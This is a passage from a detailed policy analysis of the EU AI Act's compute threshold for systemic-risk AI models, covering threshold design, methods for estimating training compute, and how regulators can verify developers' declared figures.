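Even the count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the models and gives no figure for eight. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes fall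 below 10^25 but that might exceed it. Officials who can demand a provider's records are much more likely to get the count right.

Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on the list. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 prominent models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 its three scenarios range from 61 to 528. Unlike Kumar and Manning's forecast, it projects spending on the largest run and the number of models released each year, and it counts a base model and its later refinements as one. The two forecasts still have similar central figures for the end of 2026, but both rely on Epoch's database, so a gap there would skew both.

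### Fixed, scheduled, relative or combined

A fixed number is the easiest threshold to obey because a company planning a training run can read it in the law, and no competitor's decision will change it. The disadvantage is the growth shown in the table, which the Commission can correct only by amending the number repeatedly.

The legislators could instead have written a schedule of increases into the Act. A schedule is equally predictable, but it commits the regulator to a forecast. If the threshold had started at 10^25 in December 2023 and risen fivefold a year with the trend, it would stand at 1.25 × 10^27 in December 2026, two and a half times the largest run Epoch knows of. On the public evidence, the top class would be empty, though larger runs may well have taken place in secret. The study for the Joint Research Centre suggests a softer version, in which the regulator publishes a non-binding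 range for future thresholds so that companies can plan while it keeps its discretion.

A relative threshold adjusts to the amount of compute developers have used. Kumar and Manning describe a workable version, in which the regulator records the largest training run to date at the start of each quarter and covers every model trained that quarter with at least a tenth of that compute. Providers would at least know the threshold for the quarter. If Grok 4 were the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On Epoch's estimates, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth would exceed it, and GPT-4 would no longer be covered.

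The main attraction of this design for a regulator with a fixed staff is that it covers a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but that steadiness follows largely from an assumption about the largest model's share of all training compute. If k is 1, the expected number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is 2.3 divided by that share, regardless of the models' size. Kumar and Manning use the same range of shares for every year from 2025 to 2028, and their central value of about 16% gives between 14 and 15 models. The count would rise if many more companies trained at the frontier, each with a smaller share. Their figure for 2024, when the largest new model took only about a tenth of the compute, is 31.

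Under a relative threshold, one company's choices can also determine which models are covered. If a developer used ten times as much compute as its rivals on an inefficient run, the threshold would rise tenfold and could exempt better models. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend among leading models, which a single outlier would distort less. The regulator would still need to know the sizes of runs that companies prefer to keep secret, and publishing a threshold derived from one run would reveal roughly how large that run was.

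Regulators can also combine compute with other criteria, such as benchmark scores or the number of users. The Commission can already do this in part by designating models below the threshold. This power makes a higher threshold safer, but only if the Commission uses it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations and designated no models below it, an efficient and dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would escape supervision as a systemic-risk model unless its provider came forward.

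### The dispute over updating

Pressure to change the threshold was public by the summer of 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch estimates that the French developer Mistral trained Mistral Large with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its successor with about 2.1 × 10^25. Both models exceed the present threshold but would fall well below one of 10^26.

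Some independent experts also favoured revising the threshold, along with adding a way to rebut the presumption. They included Yoshua Bengio, who later joined the scientific panel. His support matters because he is among the best-known advocates of stricter AI safety rules and has no obvious reason to want lighter duties for Mistral. A threshold that covers too many harmless models is also a safety problem if the AI Office has to spread its few evaluators across them.

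The Commission preferred to consider changes to the threshold separately from its wider effort to simplify digital law, and the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left the threshold unchanged. Separating the two had a practical advantage, since the Commission can start a delegated act by itself while the Omnibus needed a full negotiation, but it also removed the only deadline that might have forced a decision.

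An internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026, leaked that February, included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the criteria for designating systemic-risk models were among the items given lower priority, though it was unclear whether they had been dropped for the year. This order is awkward because, if the review raises the threshold, the Commission will have more models to catch by designation, which clear criteria would make easier.

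In April, while governments and experts were still waiting for the Commission to commit to an update, Bertuzzi described the problem as a conflict between adapting to the market and keeping the law predictable. The Commission had some reason to wait, because its enforcement powers were due to begin in August and changing the class just beforehand would have unsettled companies preparing to comply. The Commission would also have had to decide how many models the AI Office could supervise before the Office had supervised any.

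That excuse has since weakened. In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing the answers, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with AI, citing the scientific panel's advice. The Commission should get better evidence for choosing a threshold from these answers than from any outside forecast.

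On 23 November 2026 the Commission's published text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July, still set the threshold at 10^25 operations, and no draft of a new figure appears to be public. Even one adopted in December would probably not take effect before March 2027. Until then, a company that trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations for the European market must notify the Commission, although training the model may have taken less than a twentieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

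## Counting the compute used in training

To know whether it must notify the European Commission, a company has to estimate how many operations its training run will take. The method comes mostly from the annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

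The Commission expects a company to estimate its training compute before the run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the company must keep tracking its compute for as long as it develops the model, because any further training adds to the same total.

### The lower line at 10^23

The European Commission also uses training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, because a small company would struggle to measure generality directly. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic-risk models.

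The 10^23 figure comes from a recital under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, count as general. To convert this into compute, the Commission estimated how many operations were used to train eight models of very roughly that size, and got totals between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Parameter count alone would have been a poor guide to compute. The model with the lowest total had 3.8 billion parameters, while one with only 600 million passed 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

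The threshold is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

A company must count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which also includes work such as generating training data.

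### Two ways to estimate the total

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In a dense transformer every parameter helps to process every token, and for large models of this kind the European Commission gives a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

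Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, P is 50 billion, and entering the full trillion would overstate the compute twentyfold.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, or the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so U is typically between 20% and 60% when developers train language models. H depends on the number format, since a chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

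The architecture formula shows how much compute each stage of training took. The hardware formula includes all the work the chips did, whatever the training technique, so it cannot separate the work that counts from the rest. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both figures, because a large difference between them could reveal a mistake or an omission. The Commission lets providers use either method or a different one.

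### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense transformer, in 2024 and disclosed an unusual amount of detail about its training. The table shows both formulas applied to this model.

| | From the architecture | From the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 30.8 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, 989 trillion FLOP per second, 40% utilisation |
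| Calculation | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | (3.08 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 |
| Result | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Erben and colleagues reach the same 3.8 × 10^25 with the short formula. The chip-hours and utilisation in the second column are working assumptions, but they are plausible. Meta used 16,384 H100s, so 30.8 million chip-hours would take 78 days, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually last.

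The hardware result is about 16% higher. Part of the gap comes from the short formula, which leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text. This work grows with the length of the text, and about 5% of Llama's training used texts of some 131,000 tokens. A detailed count that includes this work comes to 4.06 × 10^25. The utilisation figure alone could account for the rest of the gap, since 37% instead of 40% would close it. Chip-hours can also include work that the architecture formula leaves out, such as steps that a developer repeats after a hardware failure.

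Erben and colleagues would combine the two results by taking their geometric mean, which is 4.1 × 10^25. In their annex they instead recommend the harmonic mean, which here gives the same figure. The choice does not affect Llama's classification, because every estimate is about four times the threshold.

### A 30% margin around a sharp line

The choice of formula does matter for a smaller model. Suppose a company trains a dense transformer with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If the two formulas' results differed by as much as they do for Llama, the hardware formula would give 1.04 × 10^25, and the company would have to notify.

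The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a company reports 0.9 × 10^25, the true figure can therefore be anywhere between 0.63 and 1.17 × 10^25, so both of the company's results are acceptable. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods in 23 cases, the results differed on average by a factor of 1.4, which is more than the margin allows. But outsiders made those estimates from published details, and a company with its own training logs should be able to make more accurate ones.

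The Act applies the threshold to the compute a provider actually used, even if its estimate was different. If a provider estimates 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith but uses 1.1 × 10^25, the Act presumes that its model is in the top class. With a 30% margin of error, a model is clearly below the threshold only if the estimate is under about 0.77 × 10^25, and clearly above it only if the estimate is over about 1.43 × 10^25.

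The guidelines do not specify what a provider should do if its estimate falls between those figures. They tell providers to notify if the estimate meets the threshold, or if they can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it, which could apply to an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 when more training is planned. A cautious provider would measure more carefully, or notify and argue that its model does not belong in the class. A notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. With the permitted margin, the actual compute in that example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25.

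### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It declined to write an exhaustive list because training methods change too quickly, but it gave examples of what to include and exclude.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a large amount of data | Yes |
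| Fine-tuning and other later training of the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (training data made by an AI model) that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger "teacher" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
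| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores this model's answers | No |
| Testing the model's abilities and safety | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Whether discarded work counts depends on why the developer discarded it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. The compute does not count if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer keeps nothing, or if engineers used an exploratory run only to learn how to train more efficiently. Erben and colleagues would also exclude abandoned runs, which they compare to the insights a developer takes from earlier research.

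The Commission had less freedom on synthetic data because a recital in the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, but would have excluded the compute used to generate any data that a developer could reuse for other models, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. The Commission's exception for public data partly addresses that practical objection.

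The choice of counting rule can greatly change the total for a merged model. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a single mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule adds the compute of all ten, giving 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. They prefer this because combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have. They admit, though, that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule is harder to exploit in this way, but it may overstate what a merged model can do.

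### When a modification creates a new provider

Many companies train a finished model further for their own purposes. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

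A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company retraining all 405 billion parameters would reach that number after 5.2 trillion tokens, or about ten million H100 hours. This would cost about $9 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price for chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning of the model on example answers used roughly 3.5 × 10^23 operations, about 1% of the pre-training compute. An outside company would have to use about 36 times as much compute as that fine-tuning to become a provider.

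A company that did so would take on the duties of the top class, because Llama's own training compute is above 10^25 and the Commission would presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company would have to notify the Commission and manage the model's systemic risks, but its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data would need to cover only the modification.

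If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. This can make the rule stricter for customers of a developer that discloses little. If Meta had kept its figures secret, for example, a company modifying Llama could have become a provider with about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise take.

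The European Commission set the threshold for modifications at a third of the original model's training compute, rather than at a fixed amount, because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications reach a third at present, and its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers through modification "only in exceptional circumstances". The test applies to each modification separately. If one company adds 30% of the original compute and another company then adds 30% more, neither reaches the threshold, although the final model has had well over a third more training than the original.

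### Judging the change by behaviour

The Commission ultimately wants to know how much a modification changed a model, but compute measures only the work that went into the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring the change directly.

Their preferred method compares what the original and modified models can do. An evaluator scores both models in the four broad domains listed in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The evaluator then adds up the sizes of the differences, counting gains and losses alike. If a modification raises reasoning by one level and lowers comprehension by half a level, the distance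 is 1.5. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so this method could catch the two companies that each added 30%.

The alternative is to compare the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. This measure detects narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do.

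The method Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer, which relies on a capability profile built from four broad domains, could miss some of the modifications that worry regulators most. A modification that made a model much better only at designing pathogens would barely change that profile. A company could also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without making it more capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding the model's tendencies to its profile, but leave this for future work. The one-third rule would probably miss these modifications too, since narrow fine-tuning takes little compute.

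Pacchiardi and colleagues accept compute as a possible stand-in for behaviour, provided that somebody tests it. A regulator would apply one common method of modification to several models, in different amounts, and check whether the compute used predicts the change in their profiles. They doubt that a single figure would suit every method, because some forms of fine-tuning achieve the same effect with far less compute than others. The Commission's guidelines cite no such experiment, and base the figure of one third on an "expectation" that this much compute will change a model significantly. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold of their own, which they consider a policy choice. The compute rule has the practical advantage that a company can apply it before modifying a model, whereas the company can test the modified model's behaviour only after paying for the modification.

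### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The rules are hardest to apply when one model's output becomes training material for the same model or for another. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers use it to improve reasoning, among other things. Erben and colleagues say that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, but that they have limited insight into how such training works elsewhere.

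The short formula leaves out much of this work. A model with P parameters needs about 2 × P operations to write a token and about 6 × P to train on it. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, the model writes ten tokens for every one used in training, which takes about 20 × P operations. The total is about 26 × P, more than four times what the formula gives. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for playing the board game Go. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would have left out over 99% of the compute.

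The compute used in reinforcement learning should probably count, since the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data and samples the developer discards. But the Commission does not mention reinforcement learning by name in its annex. It excludes the compute used to train the model that scores attempts, but does not say whether the compute used to run that model counts. It applies this exclusion even when the scoring model is the model being assessed, which is hard to reconcile with its rule that every operation contributing to parameter updates counts.

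The hardware method would count the compute used for the attempts and the scoring, but it would also count any excluded work done on the same chips. Erben and colleagues point out that utilisation logs cannot divide a chip's activity between programs running on it at the same time. To claim the exclusions, a developer would have to run the excluded work on separate chips or estimate its share of the compute from the design of the models.

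In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. Suppose a student with 50 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 operations, and generating the tokens takes another 8.1 × 10^24. The student's total is then 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the same tokens came from a public dataset, only the 3 × 10^24 would count. Read literally, the exception for public data would let the developer exempt its model from the presumption by publishing the tokens.

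In both cases the developer leaves out the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train the teacher. Counting them would put every small model distilled from Llama in the top class, however weak. But leaving them out means that the total can badly understate what a good student model has learned. When the teacher is another company's closed model, available only over the internet, the developer knows neither its size nor the chips it runs on. The developer must then guess the compute used to generate the tokens, which is nearly three-quarters of the total in this example, and still vouch for the total to within 30%.

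## Checking what a developer declares

### The duty to notify

The European Commission depends mostly on companies to report their own large models. *Article 52*, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first.

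The second date usually comes first, because companies plan large runs in advance. Erben and colleagues describe how a company's knowledge of a run grows. Three months to a year before training, the company has an approximate size in mind and knows how many chips it could get. One to three months before, it has a design and a rough quantity of data. Two to six weeks before, small-scale experiments make the estimate more reliable, and the company then commits the chips and fixes the final settings. Erben and colleagues would start the two weeks when the company commits the chips, since it then has a good estimate and has not yet spent most of the money.

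In different parts of their study, Erben and colleagues say that a company commits its chips anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training. If it commits them five days ahead and then takes the full two weeks allowed for notification, the Commission receives the notification nine days into the run. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming but has nothing to test. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final, though Article 52 requires only one notification.

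Some companies may stop training in separate runs and instead keep adding to the same model for years, so they would never reach a single moment of commitment. In that case, the study suggests counting from the day the company adopts a training plan that is expected to take the model over the threshold within a set period.

According to the European Commission, providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act for that model. Until then, a missing notification for such a model is not a breach.

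### What the notification contains

A notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the threshold. The European Commission asks for the compute figure and a description of the method, but an official who has only these may lack the inputs needed to repeat the calculation.

Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes a similar report with the expected start and end dates, the location of the computing cluster and the name of its owner. The last two would be especially useful because the official would then know whom to ask besides the developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls for itemised reports but allows reasonable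 estimates. An itemised report would suit the EU's counting rules well because an official could see whether the provider had included its fine-tuning and private synthetic data.

### A model the Commission was never told about

If the European Commission discovers a systemic-risk model that its provider has not notified, it may designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider's duties date from when the model met the threshold, not from the designation. A provider that failed to notify for a year would be answerable for the risk assessments and incident reports it missed during that time.

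The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, although it may leave out trade secrets. Competitors, researchers and former employees can compare the list with the models on sale.

The AI Office has an easier search than an arms inspector looking for a hidden factory, because the Act covers models on the Union market and a company can hardly sell a model in secret. A model that a company uses only internally is harder to notice. The European Commission treats such a model as on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

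### The developer's own records

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary model testing. All three relied on developers' own compute figures, and none had an independent technical way to verify them. Officials therefore have to check a declared figure against other evidence, much of which the same developer holds.

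A check can start with the technical documentation, which a provider of a general-purpose model must normally keep and give to the AI Office on request. It must cover the compute and time used for training, the model's design, and its known or estimated energy consumption.

An official can use the energy figure to roughly check the declared compute. An H100 in a data centre draws about a kilowatt, so a million chip-hours take about a gigawatt-hour (GWh) of electricity. At 40% utilisation, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP needs about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 5.6 GWh. If the provider reported 12 GWh in its documents, the same assumptions would imply 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The official could then ask the provider to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause, such as failed experiments that use electricity but do not count towards the threshold.

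A provider that releases a model as open source, along with its parameters and architecture, may be exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. If a company declares that training its open model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that figure may exempt it from keeping the documents an official would use to check the figure. The Commission can still ask the company for information, and anyone can count an open model's parameters, but the number of training tokens may be hard to establish.

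Training logs are more informative than a summary because they record how many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation. But the logs can be enormous, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole run. Budgets and cloud invoices are less precise, but the company and its suppliers produced them for business reasons rather than for a regulator. The Commission can request all these records from a provider.

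Erben and colleagues would treat it as evidence of non-compliance if a provider's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute differed by more than a factor of ten. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The tenfold test is too coarse for cases near the threshold, since a company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 8 × 10^24 would understate its compute by less than a factor of four. The comparison is also better at finding mistakes than fraud, because both estimates come from the same company.

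### Estimates and information from outside

The AI Office needs no legal power to use public estimates such as Epoch AI's, which are most useful for finding models that developers have not reported. But when Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too inaccurate to show whether a model near the threshold is above it. For example, an official who trusted its benchmark estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B would have wrongly suspected Alibaba of failing to report the model.

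Erben and colleagues recommend the benchmark method for finding models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and for spot-checking models whose declared compute is well below the threshold. A high score is a reason to investigate, but a developer with better data or algorithms will also score above the trend. The method is therefore most likely to raise false suspicions about the most efficient companies.

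Public information about chips can show who is able to train a large model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had looked only for large, visible data centres, and had located only 15% of the chips. Permits, company documents and satellite pictures can confirm that a cluster exists and roughly how large it is, but they do not show which model a company trained there.

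Employees may know about a run that appears in no official document. EU law already protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues propose adding secure channels for anonymous reports. Officials cannot rely on getting such reports, because someone has to come forward. But an employee can tell them which run or log to ask for, which is difficult to work out from outside.

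### Records of cloud and data-centre companies

Many developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose records cover the type of chip, the hours of use, the network between the chips and the power they draw. If one customer uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for weeks, it is probably training a large model. The chip-hours give an upper limit on the compute used in the run.

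More detailed data can help distinguish training from other work. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. That test took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested such software on customers trying to disguise their work.

Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these records from a cloud company. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also often need another government's help. It can more easily ask the developer for its copies of the bills. Erben and colleagues also suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm the declared figure. The confirmation would be less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same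 group, as at Google, because it would not be independent.

In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed a more ambitious idea, a "know-your-customer" scheme for compute providers modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. It briefly became federal policy in the United States. As Ansari describes it, cloud companies would verify who their largest customers were, who ultimately owned them, and what they wanted the chips for. The companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings to trigger when the total reached fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

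In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and to report the training to the Commerce Department. It also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements. Ansari treats the order as evidence that such reporting is workable, but nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if customers tried to deceive their cloud companies.

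The AI Act contains no equivalent scheme. The American rule on clusters would have been of limited use for the European threshold, because a cluster just large enough to be reported could perform 10^25 operations in about three days at 40% utilisation. Many much smaller clusters, which the rule would not cover, can cross that threshold within the usual length of a training run.

### Measurements by the chips themselves

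A chip that reliably counted its own operations would remove much of the guesswork from checking a developer's declared compute. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware and sorts them by readiness. The table lists the main ones that could help check training compute.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records; coarse power monitoring; site inspections; recognising training when customers cooperate |
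| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Know-your-customer checks; registers of chips; software that locates a chip |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant compute meters on chips; cryptographic proof of training; sealed areas on chips that certify what ran |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

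Some methods appear in more than one class because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not. For example, NVIDIA's H100 has counters that track its operations. Engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's built-in software can access them, so their readings are weak evidence if the chip's owner wants to deceive. A cooperative developer could still use them to support its declared figure.

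Secure meters would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work had begun in early 2026, the meters would become widespread between 2031 and 2034. The Commission could not speed this up under the AI Act's rules on models, which give it powers over model providers but not chipmakers.

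Proof of training checks a developer's declared compute against records made during training, without using a meter. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector repeats the training for a sample of the intervals and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next. This could confirm both that the run took place and how much compute it used. Researchers have yet to develop a version secure and efficient enough for a regulator to rely on.

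Koopmanschap and Barten classify checks by their purpose instead of their readiness. They have in mind a treaty restricting AI development, and they divide its enforcement into three problems:

- **Supervising known facilities**, for example with resident inspectors, cameras and repeats of declared training.
- **Tracking new chips** from the factory to a supervised facility.
- **Finding existing facilities** that nobody has declared.

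They expect the third to become unworkable before the others if dangerous models come to need less compute, because smaller sites are harder to find. They think the first two can be solved with known methods, partly because so few factories make advanced chips. But they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which are the main ones in Europe. The AI Office has no inspectors living in data centres and no control over chip sales. Their most relevant measure for checking a declared figure is repeating part of the training, which requires the developer's data, code and saved copies of the model.

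### A plausibility check

An official can already do a simpler calculation. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Its records show that it used a cluster of 3,000 H100s for 60 days. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for each chip, the cluster's absolute limit is:

3,000 × (60 × 86,400 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

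At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range for real training runs, the total is 9.2 × 10^24. The table repeats the calculation for two larger clusters over the same 60 days. The last column shows the average utilisation each cluster would have needed to match the declared figure.

| Chips | Total at 100% (FLOP) | Total at 60% (FLOP) | Total at 20% (FLOP) | Utilisation implied by 8 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
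| 3,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 52% |
| 8,000 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 20% |
| 16,000 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10% |

With 3,000 chips, the declared figure is credible, and this run is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. With 8,000 chips, the figure is possible only if utilisation was at the bottom of the usual range, so the official should ask for the utilisation log. With 16,000 chips, either the cluster spent much of the time on other work or the declared figure is too low. The company might have used the same chips for testing and failed experiments, for example, and its logs should show this.

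Two details could overturn the favourable result for the smallest cluster. If the company trained the model with 8-bit numbers, the chips' peak speed would be about twice as high, and the total at 60% utilisation would rise to 1.8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest number format when a run mixes formats and the records do not separate them, though this may overstate the total. The calculation also covers only one cluster for one period. The company may have generated training data elsewhere or fine-tuned the model later, and the compute for both can count towards the threshold.

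A check based on cluster capacity can clear a small developer more easily than a very large one. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours. An official can tell almost nothing from the cluster capacity of a company that size about whether a particular model crossed the threshold, so the official needs records of the individual training run.

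Comparing documents can reveal other signs that the declared figure is wrong. The model may perform far better than others with similar compute. A technical paper may describe a stage of training that the declared total leaves out, or the bills may cover months in which the company says it trained nothing. Dates may conflict, for instance if the company says training ended before the cluster it names was running.

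Any of these can result from a clerical error or from work that the Commission's rules exclude, so an official should ask for the missing run or the corrected date before suspecting concealment. Suspicion becomes more reasonable if the company's explanation changes or conflicts with someone else's record, such as a cloud provider's count of chip-hours.

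## Deciding cases where compute gives the wrong answer

Even an accurate compute figure can put a model in the wrong class. One company may use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model, while another builds one of the best models available with far fewer than 10^25, the threshold in the AI Act. The Act lets a provider contest the classification if its model is above the threshold but not among the most advanced, and it lets the Commission designate a model that is among the most advanced but below the threshold.

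Both errors are serious because the class has no intermediate levels, so a wrongly included model carries all the extra duties and a wrongly excluded one carries none. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) criticises the Act for treating every general-purpose model as either posing systemic risk or not, although it sorts AI systems into several tiers.

### When a provider contests the presumption

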